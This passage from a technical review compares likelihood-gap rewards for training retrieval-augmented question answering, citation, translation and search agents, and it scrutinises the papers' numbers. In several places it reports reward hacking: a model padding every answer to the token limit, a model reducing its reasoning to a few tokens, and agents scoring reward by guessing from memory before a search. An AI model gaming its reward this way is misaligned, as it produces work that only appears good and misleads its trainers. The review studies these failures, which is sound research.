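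The two models differ in far more than the reward. One went through Alibaba's general post-training, while the other trained on 74,000 examples of this kind of question answering before reinforcement learning. The 72% also seems inconsistent with the results table. The 83.8% matches the trained model's average over the six tests other than PRGB, but Alibaba's model averages 75.4% on those tests in the table, which would put its reliance at 0.46.

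The changes during training give a better indication. Accuracy without documents stayed about the same while reliance rose by 6 points, which is evidence that the model improved at reading documents without losing the knowledge that these questions test.

An accuracy reward would also raise reliance, because any improvement with documents counts toward it. The accuracy-trained model averaged 80.6% on the same six tests. If its accuracy without documents also stayed near 28%, its reliance would be about 0.53. The hybrid reward would then account for an advantage of about 0.03 over that model, rather than the 0.13 difference between the two models in the paper's comparison.

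Reliance is also an average over questions and, like the gap, can't show where an answer came from when the model already knew it.

### What the threshold test shows

Tan and colleagues chose the threshold of 1 after looking at responses to their training questions. More than 95% of the responses that scored below 1 contained no discernible information from the supporting documents, so it seems reasonable to give responses below the threshold no reward.

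The 95% figure doesn't show how many high-scoring responses are ungrounded. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses score below 1 and 96 of these are ungrounded. The other 900 might include no ungrounded responses or several hundred, and the figure would be the same. High scores matter more for a reward because training makes high-scoring responses more common. People or an independent model would have to read a sample of these responses and check whether the documents support each statement. Ideally, the sample would come from late in training, when the policy has had time to exploit the reward.

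Long responses also pass the threshold more easily, because the trainer applies it before dividing by length. A 100-token response needs an average of only 0.01 nats per token to pass, while a five-token response needs 0.2.

### An independent attempt

The CTRL-RAG paper appeared without code or models. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the hybrid reward from its description to compare it with their own method of choosing among retrieved passages. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,839 questions from Natural Questions, then trained it with the hybrid reward for 300 steps. The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets, with ten passages per question. For the last column, GPT-4o judged whether each response was equivalent to the reference answer.

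| Stage | Word overlap (F1) | Exact match | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.3 |
| Step 20 | 58.8 | 48.1 | 67.8 |
| Step 80 | 59.2 | 47.1 | 69.3 |
| Step 300 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 58.5 |

At its best, the reward improved word overlap by 0.6 points and the judged score by 2, with a slight loss in exact match. Then the model began to pad its answers. The reference answers average 3.7 tokens, but late in training every sampled response reached the 32-token limit. The average reward more than doubled, from 0.16 over the steps in which no response reached the limit to 0.35 over the steps in which every response did. As the judged score shows, most of the right answers were still present, with other text after them.

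Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the formula. The total gap can grow with every token while the divisor grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, and once the reference answer has appeared, later text cannot make the correctness check fail. They conclude that the formula always rewards padding as long as the average gap per token stays positive.

That is a little too strong, because an extra token raises $\mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T}$ only if its own gap is more than about half the response's current average gap per token. The 15 extra tokens in the longer Copenhagen answer contribute about 0.05 nats each, far below that threshold, so they lower its reward. Text copied from a supporting document could easily exceed the threshold.

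The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the different outcomes. Hsu and colleagues used a much smaller fine-tuning set and a model that gives very short answers, and they took the likelihoods from a frozen copy of the starting model. A frozen scorer always assigns the same probabilities to a given text, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. Their questions also mostly need a single fact. Several of the ten passages may contain that fact, in which case the largest drop is small, as it was with the two biographies of Utzon.

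They make no claim about training at the scale of the original run, in which responses grew at first and then settled at a stable length. But their result shows that the recipe can fail when someone else applies it to another model and dataset, even with the correctness check.

Anyone applying it elsewhere also has to identify the supporting documents, because ordinary search results aren't labeled. For their own method, Hsu and colleagues count a passage as supporting if a model that reads only that passage gives the reference answer. This works for single facts, but it would miss both documents in the Opera House example, because neither the article about the building nor the biography of Utzon answers the question alone.

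## Training experiments that score other outputs of the model

CTRL-RAG applies the likelihood gap to a response written from a fixed list of documents, and it needs labels showing which documents support the answer. Other groups have applied the gap to citations, translations, answers about pictures and a search agent's reasoning. Most of these experiments have no evidence labels, so they hide all or much of the evidence and rely on another reward to separate useful evidence from useless evidence.

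### The next step of a search agent

A search agent writes reasoning and a query, reads the results, and repeats this until it answers. Guo and colleagues want to discourage agents from guessing from memory and then searching only to confirm the guess, which they call prior-driven reasoning. An outcome reward gives such an agent full credit whenever the guess is right. Their method, Contextual Information Policy Optimization (CIPO), adds a reward for steps that depend on the latest search results.

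Suppose an agent with the Opera House question searches for the architect, and the results name Jørn Utzon. It then writes "The architect was Jørn Utzon" and a search for his birthplace, 20 tokens in all. Say the log-likelihood of this step is −8 when the results are visible and −22 when they are hidden (both numbers are invented). The gap is 14 nats, or 0.7 per token. In another rollout, the agent wrote "I think it was Jørn Utzon, but I'll check" before searching. The same step might then score −7 and −9, a gap of only 0.1 per token, because the name is still visible in the earlier reasoning when the results are hidden.

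CIPO hides the results with an attention mask, so they stay in the prompt and every later token keeps its position. Deleting 500 tokens of results would move the next step 500 positions earlier and put it directly after the query, where results normally appear.

The trainer standardizes the gaps across all the search steps in a group of rollouts and standardizes the outcome rewards separately, so that neither dominates because of its scale. For a rollout with $N$ steps, the advantage of step $t$ is

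$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} \tilde{r}_j$$

where $\tilde{r}_j$ is the standardized gap for every step but the last, and the standardized outcome reward for the last. Each step therefore gets credit for what follows it.

In the paper's notation, the gap for step $t$ measures how much the results of search $t$ influenced step $t+1$. Read literally, the formula credits that gap to the query that fetched the results, not to the reasoning that used them. Guo and colleagues describe the reward as credit for the reasoning, so the notation may contain an error. Checking their released code could resolve this.

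They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from four datasets, with 16 rollouts per question and at most five steps per rollout. They tested on the same four datasets and three others. At 7B, CIPO's average F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) was 0.504. IGPO, which rewards each step for making the correct answer more probable, was second with 0.457. CIPO had the highest score on five of the seven datasets and was within 0.006 of the best on the other two. At 3B, it averaged 0.456, against 0.409 for the next best method.

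However, on each dataset, every method's 3B score is its 7B score multiplied by nearly the same number. On Bamboogle that number is about 0.774. Step-by-step prompting without search falls from 0.354 to 0.274, IGPO from 0.501 to 0.388, and CIPO from 0.552 to 0.427. On TriviaQA the number is about 0.898. The pattern holds to within 0.003 for 83 of the 84 pairs of scores in the main results. Scores from twelve separately tested methods would not normally fall in such exact proportion, and the paper doesn't explain why they do. The 3B scores therefore add little as a second confirmation, and the pattern is a reason to repeat the whole experiment independently.

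Guo and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to classify each trajectory (an agent's complete sequence of steps) as evidence-driven or prior-driven. It classified 41.9% of CIPO's trajectories as evidence-driven, against 29.9% of IGPO's. Among trajectories with a correct answer, the shares were 70.2% and 59.4%. During training, the prior-driven share fell for CIPO and rose for IGPO. But the classifications are based only on text, so an agent that has learned to mention its search results more often could be classified as evidence-driven without relying on them more. The researchers checked the labelled evidence by hand but don't report doing the same for GPT-5.5's classifications.

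### The gap with and without an outcome reward

The most informative experiment compared agents trained with each reward alone and with both. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that relied on retrieved text supporting the reference answer, the percentage that relied on irrelevant or misleading text, and the average F1.

| Reward | 3B, supporting | 3B, irrelevant | 3B, F1 | 7B, supporting | 7B, irrelevant | 7B, F1 |
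|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 18.6 | 12.4 | 0.336 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 0.372 |
| Gap only | 43.8 | 31.7 | 0.393 | 48.5 | 28.9 | 0.430 |
| Both | 55.2 | 10.6 | 0.456 | 60.7 | 9.1 | 0.504 |

At both sizes, training on the gap alone more than doubled the agent's use of supporting evidence and of irrelevant evidence. The agent became more responsive to search results in general, but no better at choosing among them. This is expected from the formula, since the gap measures how much the evidence influences the answer, not whether it supports the answer. Adding the outcome reward reduced the use of irrelevant evidence to about 10% and further increased the use of supporting evidence.

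The "outcome only" baseline is doubtful because its F1 scores are identical to those of Search-R1-instruct in the paper's main results, on all seven datasets and at both model sizes. The scores seem to describe that system rather than CIPO with the gap removed. Without the gap, the formula for $\hat{A}_t$ gives every step the same standardized outcome reward, which is GRPO's advantage, so GRPO would be a better baseline. Guo and colleagues ran GRPO at 7B, and it averaged 0.429, practically the same as the gap alone (0.430). At 3B, they report that CIPO improved on GRPO by 12%, which implies that GRPO scored about 0.407, slightly above the gap alone (0.393).

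Compared with GRPO, the gap alone is no better than an outcome reward, though it is notable that it matches one without using any reference answers. Combining the two does help, adding 7.5 points at 7B rather than the 13.2 that the table suggests. If the percentages for the use of evidence in the top row also come from Search-R1, the gap's effect on them is uncertain too.

### Hiding other parts of the context

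Guo and colleagues then varied what the mask hides. Every version in the next table used the 3B model and kept the outcome reward.

| Hidden text | Supporting evidence used (%) | Irrelevant evidence used (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random span of the same size | 35.0 | 34.5 | 0.382 |
| Only non-supporting passages | 28.4 | 45.3 | 0.345 |
| Only supporting passages | 62.5 | 14.2 | 0.448 |
| All the latest results (CIPO) | 55.2 | 10.6 | 0.456 |

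An agent learns to rely on whatever the mask hides. When the mask hid only unhelpful passages, the agent used irrelevant evidence in 45.3% of trajectories, even though the outcome reward discouraged this. Its F1 was well below the 0.407 implied for GRPO, which has no gap reward, so a gap reward that masks the wrong passages can be worse than none. A gap reward can also be worse than none when it scores too much text. Scoring everything the agent wrote after a search, instead of only its next step, reduced the average F1 from 0.456 to 0.342.

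Hiding all the latest results worked about as well as hiding only the supporting passages, and it needs no labels. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that CIPO teaches selective use of evidence. But most of the selectivity must come from the outcome reward, since training with the same mask but without that reward led to irrelevant evidence in 31.7% of trajectories.

### Citations

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the gap to improve citations. Their model writes an answer one statement at a time and lists the numbers of the context sentences that support each statement. Write $r$ for a statement, $C$ for the whole context and $E$ for the cited sentences. A good citation should be necessary, so that removing $E$ makes the statement less likely, and sufficient, so that keeping only $E$ leaves it likely:

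$$\underbrace{\log P(r \mid C) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{drop}} + \underbrace{\log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C)}_{\text{hold}}$$

The score with the full context cancels, so the reward is $\log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)$. The statement stays fixed while the citation varies, so the model can't raise this reward by padding its answer.

The invented scores for "Utzon was born in Copenhagen" show how it works if we replace the sentences with documents and assume the noisy documents have no effect.

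| Cited | Score with only the cited documents | Score without them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 3 | −5.9 | −4.8 | −1.1 |
| Document 11 | −4.8 | −5.9 | 1.1 |
| Documents 3 and 11 | −1.2 | −6.4 | 5.2 |
| All twenty | −1.2 | −6.4 | 5.2 |

This reward favours citing both necessary documents, unlike CTRL-RAG's reward, which uses the largest single drop. But the formula has no penalty for extra citations, so citing all twenty documents scores just as well as citing only the necessary two.

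Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to cite sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward, leaving out most candidates that cited more than 384 tokens. They then used SimPO to train the model on about 2,000 questions to prefer the improved responses to the originals. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and whether each citation was relevant. Averaged over five datasets, the combined score (F1) was 73.8 for the original model, 77.5 when the best of ten citations replaced the original one, 77.9 after training, and 79.1 with both. The correctness of the answers hardly changed, from 69.6 before training to 69.8 after.

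These gains are good evidence for the reward because the judge didn't use the model's likelihoods. Tests on HotpotQA show that each half of the reward contributes. Without training, choosing among the sampled citations by the drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by the hold alone to 67.0, and by their sum to 68.8. Always choosing the longest citation gave 65.1, so length explains only part of the improvement.

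The chosen citations were slightly longer than the originals, however, so a model could learn to prefer length itself. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected responses. F1 on HotpotQA reached 71.5 with this correction but fell to 60.5 without it, lower than before training, as the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. Even with the added sentences, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lengthened citations to 195.2 tokens and reduced F1 to 64.4. Chuang and colleagues attribute this decline to SimPO, which has no term to keep the model close to its starting point.

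### Translations of sign language

*SignRAG* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the gap to translating sign language into text. The system extracts the positions of the signer's body, hands and face from a video and finds the three most similar clips in the training data. It puts the written translations of those clips into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, which also receives the encoded video. In one example, the correct translation is that people traditionally call a red envelope "lucky money". The retrieved sentences include "How do you plan to spend this lucky money?", which contains the right term but isn't a translation of the video.

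The retrieval reward is the log-likelihood gap for the model's own translation, divided by the translation's length, with negative values set to zero. The policy computes the translation's log-likelihood given the retrieved sentences, and a frozen copy computes it without them, so the policy can't increase its reward by lowering the log-likelihood without retrieval. A separate quality reward measures word overlap with the reference translation. The table gives results on CSL-Daily, a Chinese dataset. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure overlap with the reference.

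| Training | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.22 | 60.20 |
| Retrieval reward only | 31.66 | 61.37 |
| Quality reward only | 31.97 | 61.67 |
| Both | 32.91 | 62.34 |

The retrieval reward adds 0.44 BLEU-4 points on its own and 0.94 when combined with the quality reward. These gains are small, and Rao and colleagues report only one figure for each version, so chance could account for some of the difference. For comparison, adding the retrieved sentences raised BLEU-4 by 1.5 points, and pretraining on a large collection of sign-language videos raised it by 6.3.

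Rao and colleagues say that their rewards together discourage harmful reliance on retrieval. In their example, the correct translation of a video was "The weather is nice today", but the system retrieved "The supermarket is closed today". Before reinforcement learning, the model with retrieval translated the video as "The supermarket is holding an event", and afterwards it gave the correct translation. The retrieval reward probably didn't cause this correction, because the retrieved sentence must have made the wrong translation much more likely, which would have earned that translation a high retrieval reward. The quality reward is a more plausible cause, just as the outcome reward was a more plausible cause in CIPO.

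### Answers about images

A model that answers questions about images can also ignore its evidence, for example by saying that a car has four wheels without using the image. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores the model's reasoning with the full image and again with 60% of the image covered. The gap between the two scores is part of the training objective, so each update adjusts the weights directly to widen it. CIPO and SignRAG instead treat the gap as a fixed number.

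Average accuracy rose by 4.4% to 5.5% relative to ordinary training in four comparisons and by 17.5% in a fifth, where the baseline's training had collapsed. Accuracy depended heavily on the weight of the new term. A 3B model averaged 49.9% with a weight of 0.02, compared with 47.9% for GRPO, but only 34.4% with a weight of 0.04. Wang and colleagues found that a collapsed 7B model inserted unrelated words into its reasoning.

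*Evidence-RL* (2026) uses a more selective version of the gap as a reward. The trainer hides the part of the image that contains the relevant object and measures the drop in the answer's log-likelihood. It then hides three other regions of the same size and checks whether the drop for the relevant region is larger than the drops for the others. This controls for the disturbance that hiding any region causes. A correct answer gets a larger reward when the relevant region mattered more, while a wrong answer gets almost none.

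The signal is noisy for a single image. On counting questions, hiding the relevant region lowered the likelihood more than hiding other regions in 63% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Training with the evidence reward still raised Qwen3.5-9B's average over nine benchmarks from 62.5% to 73.8%, while training for correctness alone lowered it to 61.2%. About a third of the difference between the two trained models comes from MMMU, a set of college-level questions, on which training for correctness alone cut the score from 66.2% to 36.0%, so that baseline may be unusually weak. The evidence reward raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average by only 1.3 points over the untrained model.

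The trained model also became less likely to answer from prior knowledge. Some science questions in the tests came with a blank image. One asked whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons, while the trained model replied that it couldn't tell from the image.

A second version scored the model's reasoning instead of its final answer and averaged the score over the reasoning tokens. The model raised this average by dropping ordinary connecting words, and on counting questions its reasoning shrank to 3.6 tokens. The average benchmark score was only slightly lower, but little readable reasoning remained. CIPO also averages over reasoning that the policy writes, so it has the same weakness in principle, although its agent must still produce a usable query. Guo and colleagues don't report how the length of their agent's steps changed during training.

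## Training experiments that score a known correct answer

The experiments below score the reference answer and reward a search whose results make that answer more probable. The rewards in the last two sections instead mostly score text that the model wrote.

In an invented case for the earlier Opera House question, "Copenhagen" counts as one token. Its log-likelihood is −5.0 given only the question, −4.7 after a search that returns document 3, and −0.3 after a second search that returns document 11. The two searches raised it by 0.3 and 4.4 nats. These gains are the same whatever the agent then answers, so the reward depends on what the searches return but not on whether the agent uses it. The accuracy figures below don't show whether the agent used the search results either, because a correct answer from memory gets full credit.

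### A reward for every turn

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, introduced IGPO, the method that came second to CIPO in Guo and colleagues' tests. Each turn consists of some reasoning, a query and its results. Its reward is the rise in the reference answer's log-likelihood per token since the end of the previous turn, so the comparison context is the rollout before that turn. To score the answer, the trainer puts it in the agent's usual format, after a stock sentence saying there is enough information to answer. Each turn also gets a share of the gains from later turns and of the final answer's F1 score. The trainer can score all the turns in one forward pass by appending a copy of the answer for each turn and using an attention mask to hide everything after that turn from its copy.

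Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use nearly the same quantity with a different guarantee. They write $\Phi(S)$ for the logarithm of the total probability that a frozen or periodically refreshed copy of the policy gives to all accepted answers in situation $S$. Turn $k$ then earns

$$\alpha\,[\Phi(S_k) - \Phi(S_{k-1})]$$

on top of the outcome reward, and $\Phi$ counts as zero once the agent has answered. With $\alpha = 1$, the two searches in the example earn 0.3 and 4.4, and the final turn earns 0.3, for a total of 5.0. An agent whose searches found nothing would earn 0, 0 and 5.0, which is the same total. Since the extra reward adds up to the same amount whatever the agent does, it can't change which behaviour is best. This technique is called potential-based reward shaping.

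The guarantee rules out some ways of gaming the reward, but it also means that an agent that answers correctly from memory remains as good as one that reads. Any benefit must therefore come from easier learning, and there does seem to be one. Average exact match over seven question-answering datasets rose from 37.28 with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, to 41.71 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 30.15 to 33.60 for the 3B model. IGPO lacks this guarantee because its last turn earns only the outcome reward and its total reward depends on the searches.

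### Random documents as the comparison

A turn's gain combines the effects of the agent's reasoning, its query and the documents. In IG-Search, Liang and colleagues isolate the documents' effect by keeping the reasoning and the query the same in both contexts and comparing the documents with random ones, as described earlier.

They process the resulting gap before using it. The rule that sets gaps between −0.5 and 0.5 nats per token to zero, which they call a dead zone, comes first. Negative gaps outside the zone shrink to a tenth of their size, so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid searching. A gap $\Delta$ above 3 becomes $3 + \log(\Delta - 2)$, which would reduce the 4.4 in the example to 3.9. With $\tilde\Delta$ for the processed gap and $A_i$ for the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage, each token of the query gets

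$$A_i + 0.3 \times \frac{\tilde\Delta}{\text{number of tokens in the query}}$$

and all other tokens keep $A_i$. Dividing by the length of the query removes a reason to write long ones. The dead zone catches a lot of searches, 36% of them at training step 50 and 28% at step 200. Without it, average exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.416.

These experiments started from AutoRefine, a system that already rewards the final answer's F1 score and checks whether the agent's summaries contain the reference answer. Adding the log-likelihood gap raised Qwen2.5-3B's average exact match over seven datasets from 0.403 to 0.430, with gains of 2.4 to 4.9 points on the multi-hop datasets and 1.1 to 2.7 on the others. Liang and colleagues also trained both systems with three random seeds, which few experiments in this area do. The mean was 0.430 with the gap (standard deviation 0.005) and 0.405 for AutoRefine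 alone (0.008). The improvement was 3.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and between 2 and 2.5 points for models with 7 and 14 billion.

The run without the gap reward scored 0.341 on Bamboogle, but no whole number of correct answers to its 125 questions gives that score. The paper describes this as a single run, though averaging several evaluations of it could explain the figure.

The trained agent also made fewer searches per question than AutoRefine on single-hop datasets (1.3 versus 2.0), but slightly more on multi-hop datasets (2.4 versus 2.3).

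The paper's most useful test for anyone designing a gap reward varied the comparison context:

| Comparison context | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Random documents and summaries | 0.430 |
| Random documents, original summary | 0.428 |
| Low-ranked results for the same query | 0.414 |
| Empty | 0.403 |
| No gap reward at all | 0.403 |

Low-ranked results still share the question's topic, so the contrast is weaker. With an empty context, part of the gap reflects whether any documents are present, and in this experiment that effect cancelled the reward's entire benefit.

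Deletion may still work in some setups. IGPO and TIPS both compare a longer context with a shorter one, and TIPS at least gained several points. The result may depend on the next step in the calculation. Liang and colleagues add the raw gap to the advantage, so a bias in favour of any documents becomes a bonus for any search. If a trainer first subtracts the average gap of other rollouts at the same stage, a bias that all the rollouts share mostly cancels.

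### Leaving out the agent's own words

IGPO and TIPS score the reference answer after the whole dialogue, including the agent's reasoning. If the agent writes "probably Copenhagen, Aarhus or Aalborg" and then runs a useless search, "Copenhagen" becomes more probable because it now appears in the prompt, and the turn earns a reward. This only happens when the right answer is among the guesses, so the agent is rewarded for remembering it. IG-Search is less vulnerable to this because the reasoning appears in both contexts it compares, so a hint there shrinks the log-likelihood gap.

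Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce ECA in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*. ECA scores the reference answer after a prompt that leaves out the agent's words and contains only the question and the documents found so far, with duplicates removed and the rest sorted by identification number. If the agent rewords a thought or a query and gets the same documents, the score can't change. *CIGPO* (2026) had also conditioned the answer on the question and the evidence, but it used a reference model that stays frozen. ECA uses the current policy and freezes it only while scoring a batch.

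Write $\Phi(D_k)$ for the answer's log-likelihood per token given the documents found by the end of search $k$. The agent can search up to three times, and in the main version of ECA, search $k$ gets credit for all the progress from just before it to the end:

$$U_k = \frac{\Phi(D_3) - \Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}$$

The trainer then compares this gain with those of other rollouts for the same question. ECA splits eight rollouts at random into two sets of four and standardizes each rollout by the mean and standard deviation of the other set. It sets a minimum for the standard deviation, so the size of the gain can still affect the result. Under the usual GRPO formula, if one of eight rollouts finds a useful passage and the other seven find nothing, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.47 whether the passage helped a little or a lot. In a variant of ECA that limits the gain from each single search, switching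 back to the GRPO formula lowered the score by 2.0 points. The trainer limits ECA's standardized value to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage of the query and the reasoning before it. A search that returns only familiar documents can't get positive credit.

Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 8,192 questions and compared ECA with three methods that don't use likelihoods. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others, and GiGPO compares actions that different rollouts took in similar situations. The table gives average exact match over seven datasets.

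| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.19 | 37.82 |
| RLOO | 35.43 | 40.56 |
| GiGPO | 36.96 | 41.09 |
| ECA | 38.22 | 42.62 |

At 7B, ECA leads GRPO by 4.8 points, RLOO by 2.1 and GiGPO by 1.5. The lead over GRPO may overstate ECA's advantage, because GRPO's 7B model is barely better than its 3B model, which suggests that the 7B baseline run went badly. At 3B, ECA leads GRPO by one point. That difference could be chance, since there is only one score per method and the standard deviations between seeds in the IG-Search experiments were 0.5 to 0.8 points.

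The ablations also don't include a version of ECA that scores the full dialogue, so we don't know how much the evidence-only prompt contributes. Comparing ECA's scores with TIPS's published scores doesn't answer this either. TIPS's scores are lower, but outcome-only GRPO with the same 3B model scored 30.86 in the TIPS experiments and 37.19 in the ECA experiments, so most of the difference at that size exists without a likelihood signal.

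ECA changed how the 3B agent searches. The agent repeated a query in 24% of episodes before any training, 42% after GRPO training, and 25% with ECA. The rule against crediting familiar documents, which doesn't require likelihoods, probably accounts for much of this difference.

### Documents that lead to the answer without stating it

Document 3 is needed to answer the Opera House question, but it doesn't mention Copenhagen, and in the example it raised the answer's log-likelihood by only 0.3 nats. IG-Search would treat such a gap as zero. Wang, Wang and colleagues list as one of ECA's limitations that a document may supply the link to the next search without making the final answer any more probable.

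ECA credits a search with later progress, which helps in some cases. If the agent goes on to find document 11, the first search gets 4.7/6 = 0.78 and the second gets 4.4/6 = 0.73. But if the agent stops after document 3, the first search gets only 0.3/6 = 0.05, even though it was just as good.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is located. Both agents' first searches return a passage that identifies the country as Cabo Verde. The GRPO agent then repeats its query twice and answers "Cabo Verde", while the ECA agent searches for "Cabo Verde location" and finds that it is in the central Atlantic Ocean. During training, the GRPO agent's searches would have received little reward under ECA, even though the first one identified the country.

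If linking documents get too little credit, gains should be smaller on multi-hop questions. ECA's results at 3B fit this. Its average lead over GRPO is 2.2 points on the three single-hop datasets and about zero on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. At 7B it leads by 5.2 points on the single-hop datasets and 3.4 on the multi-hop ones. IG-Search's results don't fit, since its gains were larger on multi-hop questions even though it treats small gaps more harshly. The formula does give linking documents too little credit, but these experiments don't show how much that reduces performance.

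*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) avoids the problem by computing a reward from labelled passages, without likelihoods. Huang, Hou and colleagues built 14,000 training questions by joining facts from Wikidata, a public database, and recorded which passages support each step. Their coverage reward is the share of steps whose passages the agent has retrieved, so document 3 and document 11 would each earn half, in either order. Qwen3-4B trained with this reward averaged 54.34 F1 over seven datasets, against 51.25 with an outcome reward alone, and the gain on multi-hop questions was 4.81 points.

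They also tried checking whether any retrieved document contains the text of the reference answer. This signal takes much less computation, needs neither labels nor likelihoods, and reached 53.5, or nearly three-quarters of the gain. A likelihood can give partial credit and recognize a paraphrase, while a string search also rewards a document that mentions Copenhagen for an unrelated reason. The evidence on how much a likelihood adds to a string search is mixed. When Xie, Thomas and colleagues trained a 3B model with PPO and a reward that included a string check, it scored 28.19, below the 30.15 of PPO without the check and well below the 33.60 of TIPS.

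Huang and colleagues then examined whether their agent had become better at finding evidence or at using it. On 1,200 held-out questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, but at any given level of coverage, the agent's answers were not consistently more accurate than those of the agent trained on outcomes alone. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents reach each level on different questions. Still, one would expect this result from a reward assigned to the query, and a likelihood gap assigned to the query probably has the same limit.

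### Which tokens should get the credit

IG-Search and ECA differ on where in the rollout to put the reward. Both tested this with 3B models. The ECA figures are for the variant that limits the gain from each search.

| Tokens that get the credit | IG-Search | ECA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.19 |
| Query only | 43.0 | 35.27 |
| Reasoning and query | 42.2 | 38.05 |
| Whole rollout | 41.3 | 36.42 |

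Applying the reward to the query alone works best in IG-Search but worst in ECA, where it scores nearly two points below training without this reward.

Each paper has a sensible explanation of its own result, but neither explanation predicts the other paper's numbers. Liang and colleagues argue that the query determines the documents and that reasoning tokens dilute the signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that the agent decides what to look for while reasoning, so rewarding only the query separates the decision from its execution.

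IG-Search divides a fixed amount of credit among the tokens of the query, while ECA gives every chosen token the full amount, so restricting ECA to the query also reduces the total credit. But a smaller total should move the score back towards GRPO's 37.19, not past it. The models also differed. IG-Search's test used the base version of Qwen2.5, while ECA's used the instruction-tuned version, which may reason differently before a search. The discrepancy could also be due to chance, and repeating the ECA runs with a few seeds would be an easy way to check.

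The papers do agree that spreading the credit over the whole rollout is worse than keeping it on the search. Huang and colleagues found the same with coverage. F1 was 52.64 when they used coverage as a bonus for the whole rollout and 54.34 when they used it as credit for the query. It fell to 52.22 when they shuffled the credits among rollouts at the same search step, which kept the amounts the same but assigned them to the wrong queries. They didn't test credit for the reasoning before the query, so their work doesn't settle the disagreement.

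### Questions that every rollout gets wrong

All of these methods could help when every rollout fails, since an outcome reward then gives GRPO no difference between rollouts to learn from. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the question asks who directed the film that won Best Picture for 1994 (Robert Zemeckis, for *Forrest Gump*). One rollout searches for "1994 Academy Award Best Picture winner" and gets a passage naming Zemeckis, with a gap of 1.58, but its next search goes wrong and it answers with the name of a producer. Another searches for "best picture movies", gets a general page about the award, with a gap of 0.08, and answers Steven Spielberg. An outcome reward scores both rollouts the same, while the gap favours the more precise query.

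Such questions made up 58% of the batch at the start of IG-Search's training and 10% at the end. In ECA's 3B run, all eight rollouts failed on 3,285 of 8,192 questions (40%), and the evidence score supplied a signal for 97.8% of them.

A training signal on failed questions doesn't necessarily help, though. The query-only version of ECA also supplied one for 98.0% of its failed questions and ended up worse than GRPO. Huang and colleagues tested where coverage credit helps by restricting it to some questions. Compared with giving credit everywhere, average F1 fell by 2.27 points when they gave it only for questions on which all rollouts had the same outcome reward, and by 0.32 when they gave it only for questions on which the outcome rewards differed. Most of the benefit therefore came from questions where the outcome reward already provided a signal. Each restriction also reduced the total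 amount of credit, and their graded outcome reward ties less often than a right-or-wrong one, so failed questions may matter more in the other experiments. Still, providing a signal where the outcome reward gives none seems to explain less of the benefit than the papers on these methods suggest.

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same gain to decide which partly finished rollouts to extend, so it allocates the sampling budget selectively. It doesn't attach a reward to any token.

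### Writing questions that need their documents

The gap can also shape the training data. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model together, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that learns to answer them by searching. An earlier system of this kind, Dr. Zero, rewards the proposer for questions that are difficult for the solver, but a difficult question doesn't necessarily require several documents. When Qian and colleagues reproduced Dr. Zero with a 3B model, 96% of the questions it labelled multi-hop had their answer in the passage the proposer started from.

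Dr. Free gives the proposer a chain of linked facts with a passage for each, and rewards a multi-hop question $q$ with answer $a$ according to

$$g = \log P(a \mid q, \text{all passages}) - \max_{b} \log P(a \mid q, b)$$

where $b$ runs over possible shortcuts: no documents, the starting passage alone, the results of a single search, and each passage of the chain alone. Both terms are averages per token, and a negative $g$ earns nothing.

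The earlier table of invented scores for "Utzon was born in Copenhagen" shows the effect (using sums for simplicity). With documents 3 and 11, the answer scores −1.2, and the best shortcut is document 11 alone, at −4.8, so $g$ is 3.6. For the plain question with two biographies, either biography alone scores −1.3, and $g$ is 0.1. The ordinary gap is 5.2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. With two documents, comparing with single passages amounts to taking the smallest drop in score from deleting one of them, so a question earns a high reward only if it needs both. Tan and colleagues take the largest drop instead.

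With a 3B model, the solver averaged 0.375 exact match when the proposer trained on this reward, 0.343 when the proposer trained on difficulty with the same chains of facts, and 0.306 when it was untrained. Removing the starting passage from the list of shortcuts lowered the average to 0.316, and removing the empty context lowered it to 0.330. ECA's GRPO baseline reached 0.372 with the same model and test sets after training on existing questions, so Dr. Free's generated questions were about as useful as the existing ones.

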